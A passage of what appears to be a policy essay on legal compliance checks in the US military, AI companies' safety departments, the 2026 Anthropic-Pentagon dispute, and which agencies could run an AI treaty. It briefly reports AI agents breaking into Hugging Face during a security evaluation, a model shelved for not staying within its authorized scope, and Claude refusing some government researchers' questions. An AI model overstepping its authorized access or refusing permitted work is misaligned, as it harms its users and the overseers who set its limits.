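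The CIA got its answer in two opinions of 1 August 2002, which John Yoo largely drafted and his superior, Jay Bybee, signed. The federal torture statute covers acts intended to cause "severe" pain. Yoo defined that word using statutes on emergency medical care, and concluded that the pain had to be as intense as that of a serious injury such as organ failure. He added that an interrogator would be guilty only if causing such pain was his precise objective, and that the statute could not limit interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. The second opinion approved ten methods for interrogating Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding.

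In October 2002 officers at Guantánamo asked to use stress positions, isolation and other harsh interrogation methods, and lawyers for the armed services warned that some of these might be illegal. Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began a wider review. She stopped when the chairman told her that William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, wanted her to. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of the methods on 2 December.

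Nobody had consulted Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel. He learned of the abuse from the head of the Navy's criminal investigators and complained to Haynes. On 15 January 2003 he gave Haynes an unsigned memo that described the methods as cruel at best and torture at worst, and said he would sign it that day unless Rumsfeld suspended the methods. Rumsfeld suspended them within hours.

Rumsfeld then set up a working group to reconsider the methods, and Yoo gave it an opinion much like the one from 2002. The services' top uniformed lawyers objected in writing. Officials told the group to treat Yoo's opinion as binding and finished its report without showing Mora the final version. In April Rumsfeld approved a shorter list of 24 methods.

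Jack Goldsmith, a conservative law professor, took over the Office of Legal Counsel that October. In December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's 2003 opinion. In June 2004 he withdrew the 2002 opinion on the meaning of torture and resigned.

### Did the government correct itself?

Nuñez-Mietz thinks the government's own procedures corrected the policy. In his account, officials broke the rules while they kept most lawyers away, and policy moved back toward the treaties as more lawyers returned to the process. The rival explanation is that outsiders forced the change. CBS broadcast photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in April 2004. That June, the 2002 opinion leaked and the Supreme Court ruled for detainees. In December 2005, Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

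The timing of the early events supports Nuñez-Mietz's argument. Mora got the methods suspended fifteen months before the photographs appeared, and Goldsmith gave the Pentagon his instruction four months before they did. But Mora had threatened to create a signed record, which worried Haynes partly because outsiders might read it one day.

The later timeline suggests that outsiders mattered more than the government's lawyers. Goldsmith had doubted the 2002 opinion for months but withdrew it only after it leaked, and he left the approval of the CIA's ten methods in place. His successor called torture abhorrent in the replacement opinion but added in a footnote that the earlier approvals would still stand. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, the office's next acting head, secretly approved waterboarding again, before the White House had nominated him for the permanent job. The CIA did not waterboard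 anyone after March 2003, but it used other harsh methods until 2007. President Obama ended the program in 2009, and in 2015 Congress passed a statute limiting every agency to the interrogation methods in an Army manual.

Lawyers inside the government reversed part of the military program, where several offices had to cooperate, and outsiders did most of the rest. Goldsmith's conduct is good evidence of the legal profession's influence, since the administration that wanted the opinion had also chosen him. But the opinion, which few lawyers would now defend, lasted 22 months, largely because so few lawyers were allowed to read it.

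Congress responded to disputes like these in 2004 by protecting military lawyers' advice. The Army's version, FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 7037*, forbids any "officer or employee of the Department of Defense" to interfere with the independent legal advice of the judge advocate general, the Army's top uniformed lawyer. It gives the same protection to judge advocates who advise commanders in the field. But the statute does not bind the Justice Department or protect the adviser's job.

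### The dismissals of February 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the second gap soon after he took office. In February 2025 he fired Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, the judge advocates general of the Army and Air Force. According to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*, the Navy's judge advocate general had already retired, but Rutledge, reporting for ProPublica, counts the Navy's top lawyer among those Hegseth fired.

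Hegseth told Fox News that he wanted lawyers who weren't "roadblocks". He called the dismissed leadership a "small group of insulated officers who perpetuate the status quo". In a 2024 book, he had likewise accused military lawyers of restricting soldiers too much. An elected president's defense secretary can reasonably want advisers he trusts, and cautious lawyers sometimes forbid what the law allows. But Katyal recommended insulating officials who may have to give unwelcome advice.

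In 2026 Hegseth ordered a "hard reset" of the military's legal work. He wanted uniformed lawyers to focus on areas such as military justice, cyberspace and the law of armed conflict, and to leave environmental questions at bases and other civilian matters to civilian lawyers. In theory, this could give commanders more legal advice about fighting.

### Strikes on suspected drug boats

On 2 September 2025 American forces began killing people on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. The government's case depends on whether the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. In an armed conflict, the law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters on sight. Otherwise, the people on the boats are criminal suspects, and soldiers may not kill them unless they pose an immediate threat. President Trump determined that a conflict exists. Dan Maurer, a law professor and former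 Army lawyer, replies that smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack. Even Yoo has written that the strikes risk crossing the line between crime-fighting and war.

These comments appear in *Top military lawyer raised legal concerns about boat strikes*, a November 2025 NBC News report reposted by the site digitpatrox. Citing six sources, NBC News said the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which ran the operation, warned in August that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings. Three people identified him as Colonel Paul Meagher. More senior officials, including some at the Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him.

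The Pentagon denied this. The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump's 'drug boat' strikes* also quotes a statement by Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell that no Pentagon lawyer "with knowledge of these operations" had raised concerns with lawyers in the chain of command about "the strikes conducted thus far". The denial may not cover Meagher's objection, which reportedly came before any strikes.

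If NBC's sources are right, the February dismissals had not silenced lower-ranking lawyers. Six months later, Meagher gave an unwelcome opinion, as the 2004 statute entitled him to do, and his superiors turned to the Justice Department instead. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, had suspected as much in Defense One's *Legal experts fear Trump admin is ignoring JAGs on cartel strikes* (2025). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, adds that an executive order requires military lawyers to follow the Justice Department's reading, and compares the method to the one behind the torture opinions.

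The resemblance is fairly close. The administration sought the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion in July, before the first strike, and the opinion found that troops who took part would not face prosecution, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*. A CIA official had called the 2002 opinion a "golden shield" because it offered similar protection. The New York Times found, according to The Independent, that the new opinion relied entirely on the president's own assertions, much as the British attorney general relied on Tony Blair's in 2003.

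Few lawyers seem to have shaped the decision. Just Security cites a Washington Post story in which an official said there had been no dissent among Pentagon lawyers or on a "restricted" interagency panel of eight lawyers. The same story reported that the administration had removed government lawyers who raised concerns. Both claims could be true, since a panel is more likely to agree after lawyers with concerns have been removed. Ingber, who usually stresses how much ordinary procedure restrains a president, told The Intercept (2025) that the strikes were "manifestly unlawful even under the most permissive wartime legal frameworks".

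Lawyers have still been present at the strikes. After the first strike left survivors, Admiral Frank Bradley consulted Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer at Joint Special Operations Command, before he ordered a second (Turse 2025, *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that every strike has a legal officer who must decide whether it is lawful (USA Today, quoted in Alexander, *What is your view?*). But a lawyer who has to assume that an armed conflict exists can only judge whether a particular boat is a proper target. Just Security raises the question of whether military lawyers had instructions to limit their advice in this way. If they did, their presence made the strikes easier to carry out, but they did not test the assumption of an armed conflict, on which the rest of their advice depended.

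The strikes have continued. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reports that one on 30 November 2026 killed six people. Alaska Native News' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue 'Murder' Spree* puts the total at 250 or more.

### Departures and reassignments in 2026

In 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. Dalton had tried to review the Guantánamo methods from the same post. Widmar told Rutledge that he was leaving "for personal reasons", after two years of living apart from his wife. The chairman, General Dan Caine, praised Widmar's understanding of the duty "to always speak truth to power". Critics see his departure as part of a pattern of senior officers leaving early with little explanation. Nothing public contradicts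 Widmar's account, so his case is weak evidence of pressure on lawyers.

Another complaint concerns the government's use of military lawyers for civilian work. Starting in September 2025, the administration authorized about 600 of them to serve as immigration judges to reduce a national case backlog. In January it began using more of them as federal prosecutors in cases with no direct connection to the military. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, told Military Times that they had looked like a convenient resource because they couldn't quit. He thinks such assignments damage the rule of law because an officer can't refuse a lawful order to take one.

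The effect on treaty compliance is probably small so far. The government had actually moved only dozens of lawyers by June 2026, according to Novelly (2026), *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, and the services have several thousand. A House committee rejected a ban on giving the lawyers assignments without a military connection. The Senate Armed Services Committee instead asked Congress's auditors to report by April 2027 on how the lawyers were chosen and how their absence affected military justice and readiness.

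### The January 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon's AI strategy is about procedures more than people. Hegseth issued it on 9 January 2026 in a memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. Under the memo, the under secretary for research and engineering must create a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can "waive non-statutory requirements" and send other obstacles up for a quick decision. Officials must also remove "blockers" in data sharing, security approvals for software, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, as well as in any other policy that slows experiments or fielding.

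Hegseth's reason is speed. He argues that the United States is in a race and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. In Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers to testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Some Pentagon rules should be dropped, such as the Air Force's leftover Open Skies warnings.

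The memo also gave the Pentagon 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into its contracts for AI services. A company that accepts them can't forbid a lawful military use of its model. Under these terms, the government's lawyers decide which uses are lawful. The company therefore depends on the independence of those lawyers, whose advice it will probably never see.

The memo doesn't mention legal reviews or arms control clearance, but its wording is broad enough to cover both, because in the United States they rest mainly on the Pentagon's own directives.

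| Check | What it rests on | Could the board waive it for an AI project? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge advocates' independent advice | Statute | No |
| Chemical companies' declarations and inspections | Statute | No |
| Export licenses | Statute, with an executive order on how four departments review them | No, but a president could change the review |
| Authority to negotiate an international agreement | State Department rules | No, since they belong to another department |
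| Clearance by the compliance review groups | Pentagon directive | Apparently yes |
| Legal review of a new weapon | Pentagon directives and service rules | Apparently yes |
| Senior approval of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09, with a statutory duty to tell Congress about changes and waivers | Apparently yes, if the Pentagon tells Congress |

Suppose the air force laboratory gives its gas drone an AI model that finds people hiding in a building. The board couldn't lawfully waive the ban on using irritant gas as a method of warfare, because a ratified treaty binds the government even where no statute repeats it. But it could apparently waive the clearance that would have alerted a treaty lawyer to the drone, leaving nobody assigned to check compliance with the ban. No waiver of this kind has become public, and the board may have spent its time on software approvals.

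### What would protect the lawyers

Putting a check in a statute prevents the board from changing it and gives officials a better reason to refuse an order, but it doesn't guarantee that leaders will comply. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has denied that Congress can impose some limits in the latest defense act and has refused to follow others. Congress then has to use its control of funding, its hearings or, in the extreme, impeachment.

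Fixed terms have given little protection so far. A judge advocate general normally serves four years, but Berger and Plummer lost their posts anyway. A milder protection is to make the president explain a dismissal, which Congress has tried for inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside agencies. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. Keeping a general in a post against the wishes of the commander in chief would be harder still.

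Reporting to Congress can help even when the adviser has lost his job, because someone outside the department learns of the dispute. American law already requires the Pentagon to report its special access programs to the defense committees, though it may tell only the senior members about the most sensitive ones. A similar duty to report every waived legal review would let Congress see what the board was doing. Whether anybody acted on them would depend on politics. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), but this year's defense bill remains unfinished. Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that a united Congress could use that bill to end the boat strikes.

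Courts can force a government to defend its reasoning, but they are slow. The Supreme Court did not hold until 2006 that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standard of humane treatment covered prisoners from al-Qaeda. In June 2026 civil rights groups asked a federal court in New York to order the release of the boat strike opinion, and the government claimed that executive privilege protected it. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Argue Trump Orders Have 'Murdered Over 210 Civilians'* reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer asked whether the same claim would cover any opinion from that office. Relatives of some of the dead have also sued. Prisoners and bereaved families can claim an injury in court, but a secret weapons test that breaks an arms control treaty may injure nobody, and then it is hard to see who could sue.

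## Compliance departments inside AI companies

A defense secretary can dismiss a judge advocate general but not a compliance officer at a private company. In principle, an AI developer's staff could therefore refuse things that a government's own lawyers no longer dare to refuse. But companies aren't parties to treaties, so an international rule reaches their staff only after someone has turned it into a law, a license condition or a company policy.

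### From a control list to a signature

Companies have applied international export lists for decades. Suppose an American maker of glass-lined reactors hires an AI developer to train a model on its unpublished drawings to give its engineers design advice. The Australia Group's controls, and the American regulations based on them, cover both such reactors and the know-how for making them. Sending the know-how abroad counts as an export. If an engineer in Vietnam could get the drawings out of the model, the developer would probably need a license before giving that engineer an account.

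A developer's policy might forbid training on a customer's technical files until the export staff have classified them. Before release, the same staff would check which countries' users can access the model. A named employee signs the license application and risks prosecution for knowingly signing a false one.

The State Department's arms export regulations specify who may sign for a company, and call this person an "empowered official". The official must work for the company in a position with some authority over policy or management, and must understand the export laws. The official must also be free to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, and to refuse to sign without being punished for it. These requirements nearly match the four conditions of access, authority, protection and competence. The government spells them out more fully for private arms makers than the Pentagon's directive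 does for the Pentagon's own compliance review groups. But the company still pays the official's salary, and retaliation can be hard to prove.

### What AI developers must run

The rules written for AI developers are newer and mostly less specific about people.

| Rule or pledge | Main demands | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models, report serious incidents | Binding since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
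| EU code of practice | A detailed way to meet those rules | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Annual audits | Audits binding from 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 |

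The EU code comes closest to describing a compliance department. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to assign responsibility for each serious risk at every level of the company, and to give whoever is responsible enough staff, money and information. A company that signs the code can use it to show it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

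California lets each large developer write its own safety framework and legally requires the developer to follow it while it is in effect. The company can weaken the framework, but if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do during training and use, and to make sure that they don't break into computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator both check those controls. They report to an independent board committee, which must make sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point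 AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

In principle, this lets the internal team bypass a chief executive who doesn't want to hear from it. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. An earlier executive order, from June, could let the government examine advanced models itself, but it only "asks for" a month's access before release, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

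### Whether such departments change conduct

Sociologists have studied this longest in employment law. The 1964 Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without specifying what an employer had to do to comply. Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 American organisations for a 1992 article and found that they responded by creating offices and written policies, which served as visible symbols of compliance. In 2011 she and several colleagues published a study of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges had become more likely over time to treat such offices and policies as evidence that an employer did not discriminate, and so had gradually adopted as the legal standard a form of compliance that employers had devised.

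AI companies could easily repeat this. They are writing their own frameworks and meeting to agree on best practices, which a future judge or regulator may treat as the standard of reasonable care.

Edelman's work leaves open the possibility that some of these offices are useful. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programs at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with changes in who became a manager. Diversity training was among the least effective programs. Those that made a particular person or committee responsible for results produced the broadest gains for women and Black employees, which gives some support to having a named officer who signs.

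Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Many had adopted only parts of a compliance system, and firms that had faced enforcement by the regulator tended to have adopted more. Formal systems seemed to improve how firms handled compliance from day to day, but managers' values and the resources they provided also mattered. The businesses reported on themselves, so the survey is better evidence about how they managed compliance than about how often they broke the law.

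Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003) gave the name "management-based regulation" to rules that require a firm to plan for its own risks, instead of prescribing which equipment it must install or what result it must achieve. They developed the idea from American rules on food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals. In their view, it suits industries where firms differ too much for one technical standard and regulators can't easily measure results. AI meets both conditions, and the California law and the EU code take this approach.

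In 2007, Lori Bennear tested whether requiring firms to plan reduces pollution, using data on about 31,000 American factories. Fourteen states had required manufacturers to write plans for reducing toxic pollution, and plants in those states improved measurably compared with plants elsewhere. The states generally didn't require firms to carry out the plans, so planning alone apparently did some good. This result may not carry over to AI companies. A factory can save money by cutting waste, while an AI developer's plan may call for delaying its most valuable product. Factories also report their toxic releases in pounds, but there is no agreed unit for the danger an AI developer avoids.

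### Promises and incidents in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models grow more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that a new version in February 2026 dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company is most tempted to skip a safeguard in a close race, so Anthropic removed the pledge from the situation in which it would have mattered most. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a careful developer that stops alone only lets a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic also announced the change, which is better than keeping a pledge it didn't intend to honor, but it didn't need any outsider's agreement to make it.

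Another problem is that a compliance department can meet every deadline it has without informing the injured party. An incident in Australia in June 2026 involved access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about it in August but told Australia only on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but it defines the term narrowly, and access to a portal may not qualify. Even a report filed on time would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to the Australian government.

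The same companies also stopped work they wanted to do. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It paused training of its latest models again in September after further incidents. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

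The shelved release is the best evidence that an internal check can constrain a company, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model and nothing in the accord or California's law obviously required it to hold back. The training pauses are weaker evidence, since they came after incidents that had already embarrassed the company. It isn't public whether compliance staff, engineers or the chief executive made any of these decisions. Commercial interest may also have influenced them, because businesses don't want an agent that acts outside its instructions.

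### When the customer is the military

The American armed forces and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. By early 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither prohibition came from a treaty. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It couldn't shut down a model once it was installed, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have learned of a violation only if somebody reported it.

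In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", the kind of term that the AI strategy made standard the following January. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that surveillance law predated what AI can do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time for any exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage terms.

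On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

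The Pentagon has a serious argument. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. A model that refuses an order during a battle could also get soldiers killed. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. A company doesn't command anyone by declining to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe, but if every capable supplier declined, the effect on the armed forces would be much the same as a veto.

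Other suppliers did not decline. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the action against Anthropic. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", and The Decoder commented that the "lawful" wording leaves plenty of room. OpenAI also published three red lines, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War* reproduces. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

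OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it supplies its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software there, which lets it verify that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, OpenAI accepted looser wording than Anthropic but kept more ability to see what the customer was doing. But the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates", Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, citing records obtained through a lawsuit.

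Google followed in April, a day after employees urged its chief executive to reject military work, according to Financial Express' *AI for warfare*. Its contract reportedly states that the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations and requires it to help adjust its safety filters on request. TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify these terms. By the end of August, the Pentagon's AI portal offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

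### What the courts made of the refusal

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The statute before her concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no sign of one. Michael had written to Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. But Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

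In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. That law covers a risk from "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling, which depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

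In 2025, Claude refused some questions from researchers at a government agency. The Washington court counted the refusals as evidence that the model might fail the military in an operation. In the other court, Lin had treated them as a minor problem with the ordinary commercial version, which Anthropic had worked promptly to fix.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

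So far, Anthropic's refusal seems to have hurt the company more than it has constrained the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, while the armed forces still had three other suppliers. A refusal has more force when the product has no substitute, and the government came back after Anthropic built a model that seemed to have none. In April, weeks after the ban, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding security flaws. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency was already using it.

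A treaty would put a company in a better position than Anthropic was in, because an "any lawful use" contract wouldn't cover a use the treaty had made unlawful. But the Washington ruling, if it survives, makes it risky to build that limit into the model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority counted Claude's training as a possible constraint on operations, even though Anthropic can't change the model after delivery. A developer that trained its model to refuse work on the gas drone could lose its military contracts if the Pentagon's lawyers had decided the drone was legal.

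## Which agencies would run an AI treaty, and could they constrain the security establishment

An AI company that refuses a military job can lose the work to a competitor, as Anthropic did. If a treaty forbade the job, the Pentagon's own officials would have to refuse it too, and some agency would have to make sure they did. No agency has that task today, and existing AI agreements either exempt the armed forces or leave it unclear who would apply them.

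### The agreements so far

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened the first binding AI treaty for signature. Its parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including Britain, Israel, Japan and the United States. Only the European Union had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

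The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments get credit for signing a binding treaty well before they have to change anything at home. While a signatory decides whether to ratify, though, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

Article 26 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". That covers authority, protection and competence, three of the four conditions. But Article 3 lets parties exempt anything related to their national security interests, and excludes national defense altogether. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that the security exemption applies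 whatever kind of organisation does the work, so a private firm training a model for an intelligence agency could also benefit.

The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act also applies no matter who runs the system, according to an EU document on EU Monitor. But it covers only systems used exclusively for national security, so a commercial model isn't exempt just because an army also buys it. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to member states, so the EU couldn't easily extend the act to a defense ministry's secret model.

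In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the two governments use different names for the dialogue and promise a further exchange in or by November. Early in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

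Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's official news agency was less specific. In its account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" and preventing security risks.

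*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. A compliance office couldn't do much with Bessent's version until someone decided which operations are "major" and whether an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in ten minutes counts as "involved".

### What the draft treaties leave to governments

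Researchers have proposed much more demanding treaties. Many of these would limit computing power, because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs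 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. The chip limit therefore gives inspectors time to notice a violation, though not much for the smaller runs.

The ban applies to governments, including their secret military laboratories, as well as to companies. In *If Anyone Builds It*'s annotated draft, Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence itself and to "prohibit and prevent" others from doing so within its jurisdiction.

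The proposal is less clear about who would stop the laboratory. Scher and colleagues expect verification to rely on "a combination of existing and new authorities", and they want intelligence agencies and police to help find the chips. Intelligence agencies are good at finding hidden equipment, but they may also own some of it. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls itself illustrative and says its writers aren't well versed in international law.

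Another plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for national AI regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The forum post *local detours on a narrow path* questions whether such regulators could exist in China, citing evidence from Chinese technology, finance and energy regulation. The dismissals of American military lawyers in 2025 raise some doubt about the United States too.

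### Six American candidates

| Body | Main job | Useful skills | Sight of secret military work | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's arms control bureau | Negotiating and monitoring treaties | Treaty law, diplomacy | Has cleared staff, but each program decides whom to admit | Can speak for the country abroad, but can't make the Pentagon answer |
| Commerce's export licensers (BIS) | Licensing exports | Chips, supply chains, investigations | Little | Can demand records and penalize exporters |
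| Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing commercial models | AI engineering | Works with security agencies, but has no right to enter their programs | Relies on companies' cooperation |
| Energy's weapons laboratories | Designing and maintaining nuclear weapons | Supercomputing, nuclear secrets | Very good for nuclear work | Little over commercial AI |
| Pentagon | Running the armed forces | Weapons testing, treaty review | The best, though its access lists exclude most of its own staff | Commands its own units and writes suppliers' contracts |
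| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating federal AI policy | Law, investing, management | Very good through its leaders | No new ones announced |

President Trump created the last of these on 4 October 2026, and its name uses his preferred term for AI. His announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), named four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. None of the four leaders comes from the State, Commerce or Energy Departments, which have most of the government's experience with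 treaties, chips and nuclear inspections.

The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says the administration isn't presenting it as a regulator. The force will also review how the government handles reports of AI incidents under its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which relays Reuters. This review could be useful for the incident channel with China.

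The force would be an awkward choice to run a treaty that limited the security establishment. Clayton could probably see almost any intelligence program, but he also supervises the agencies that run those programs. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes four people trained as lawyers, two of whom spent years in technology businesses. None seems to have worked in arms control, though they could hire people who have.

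### Britain, the EU and China

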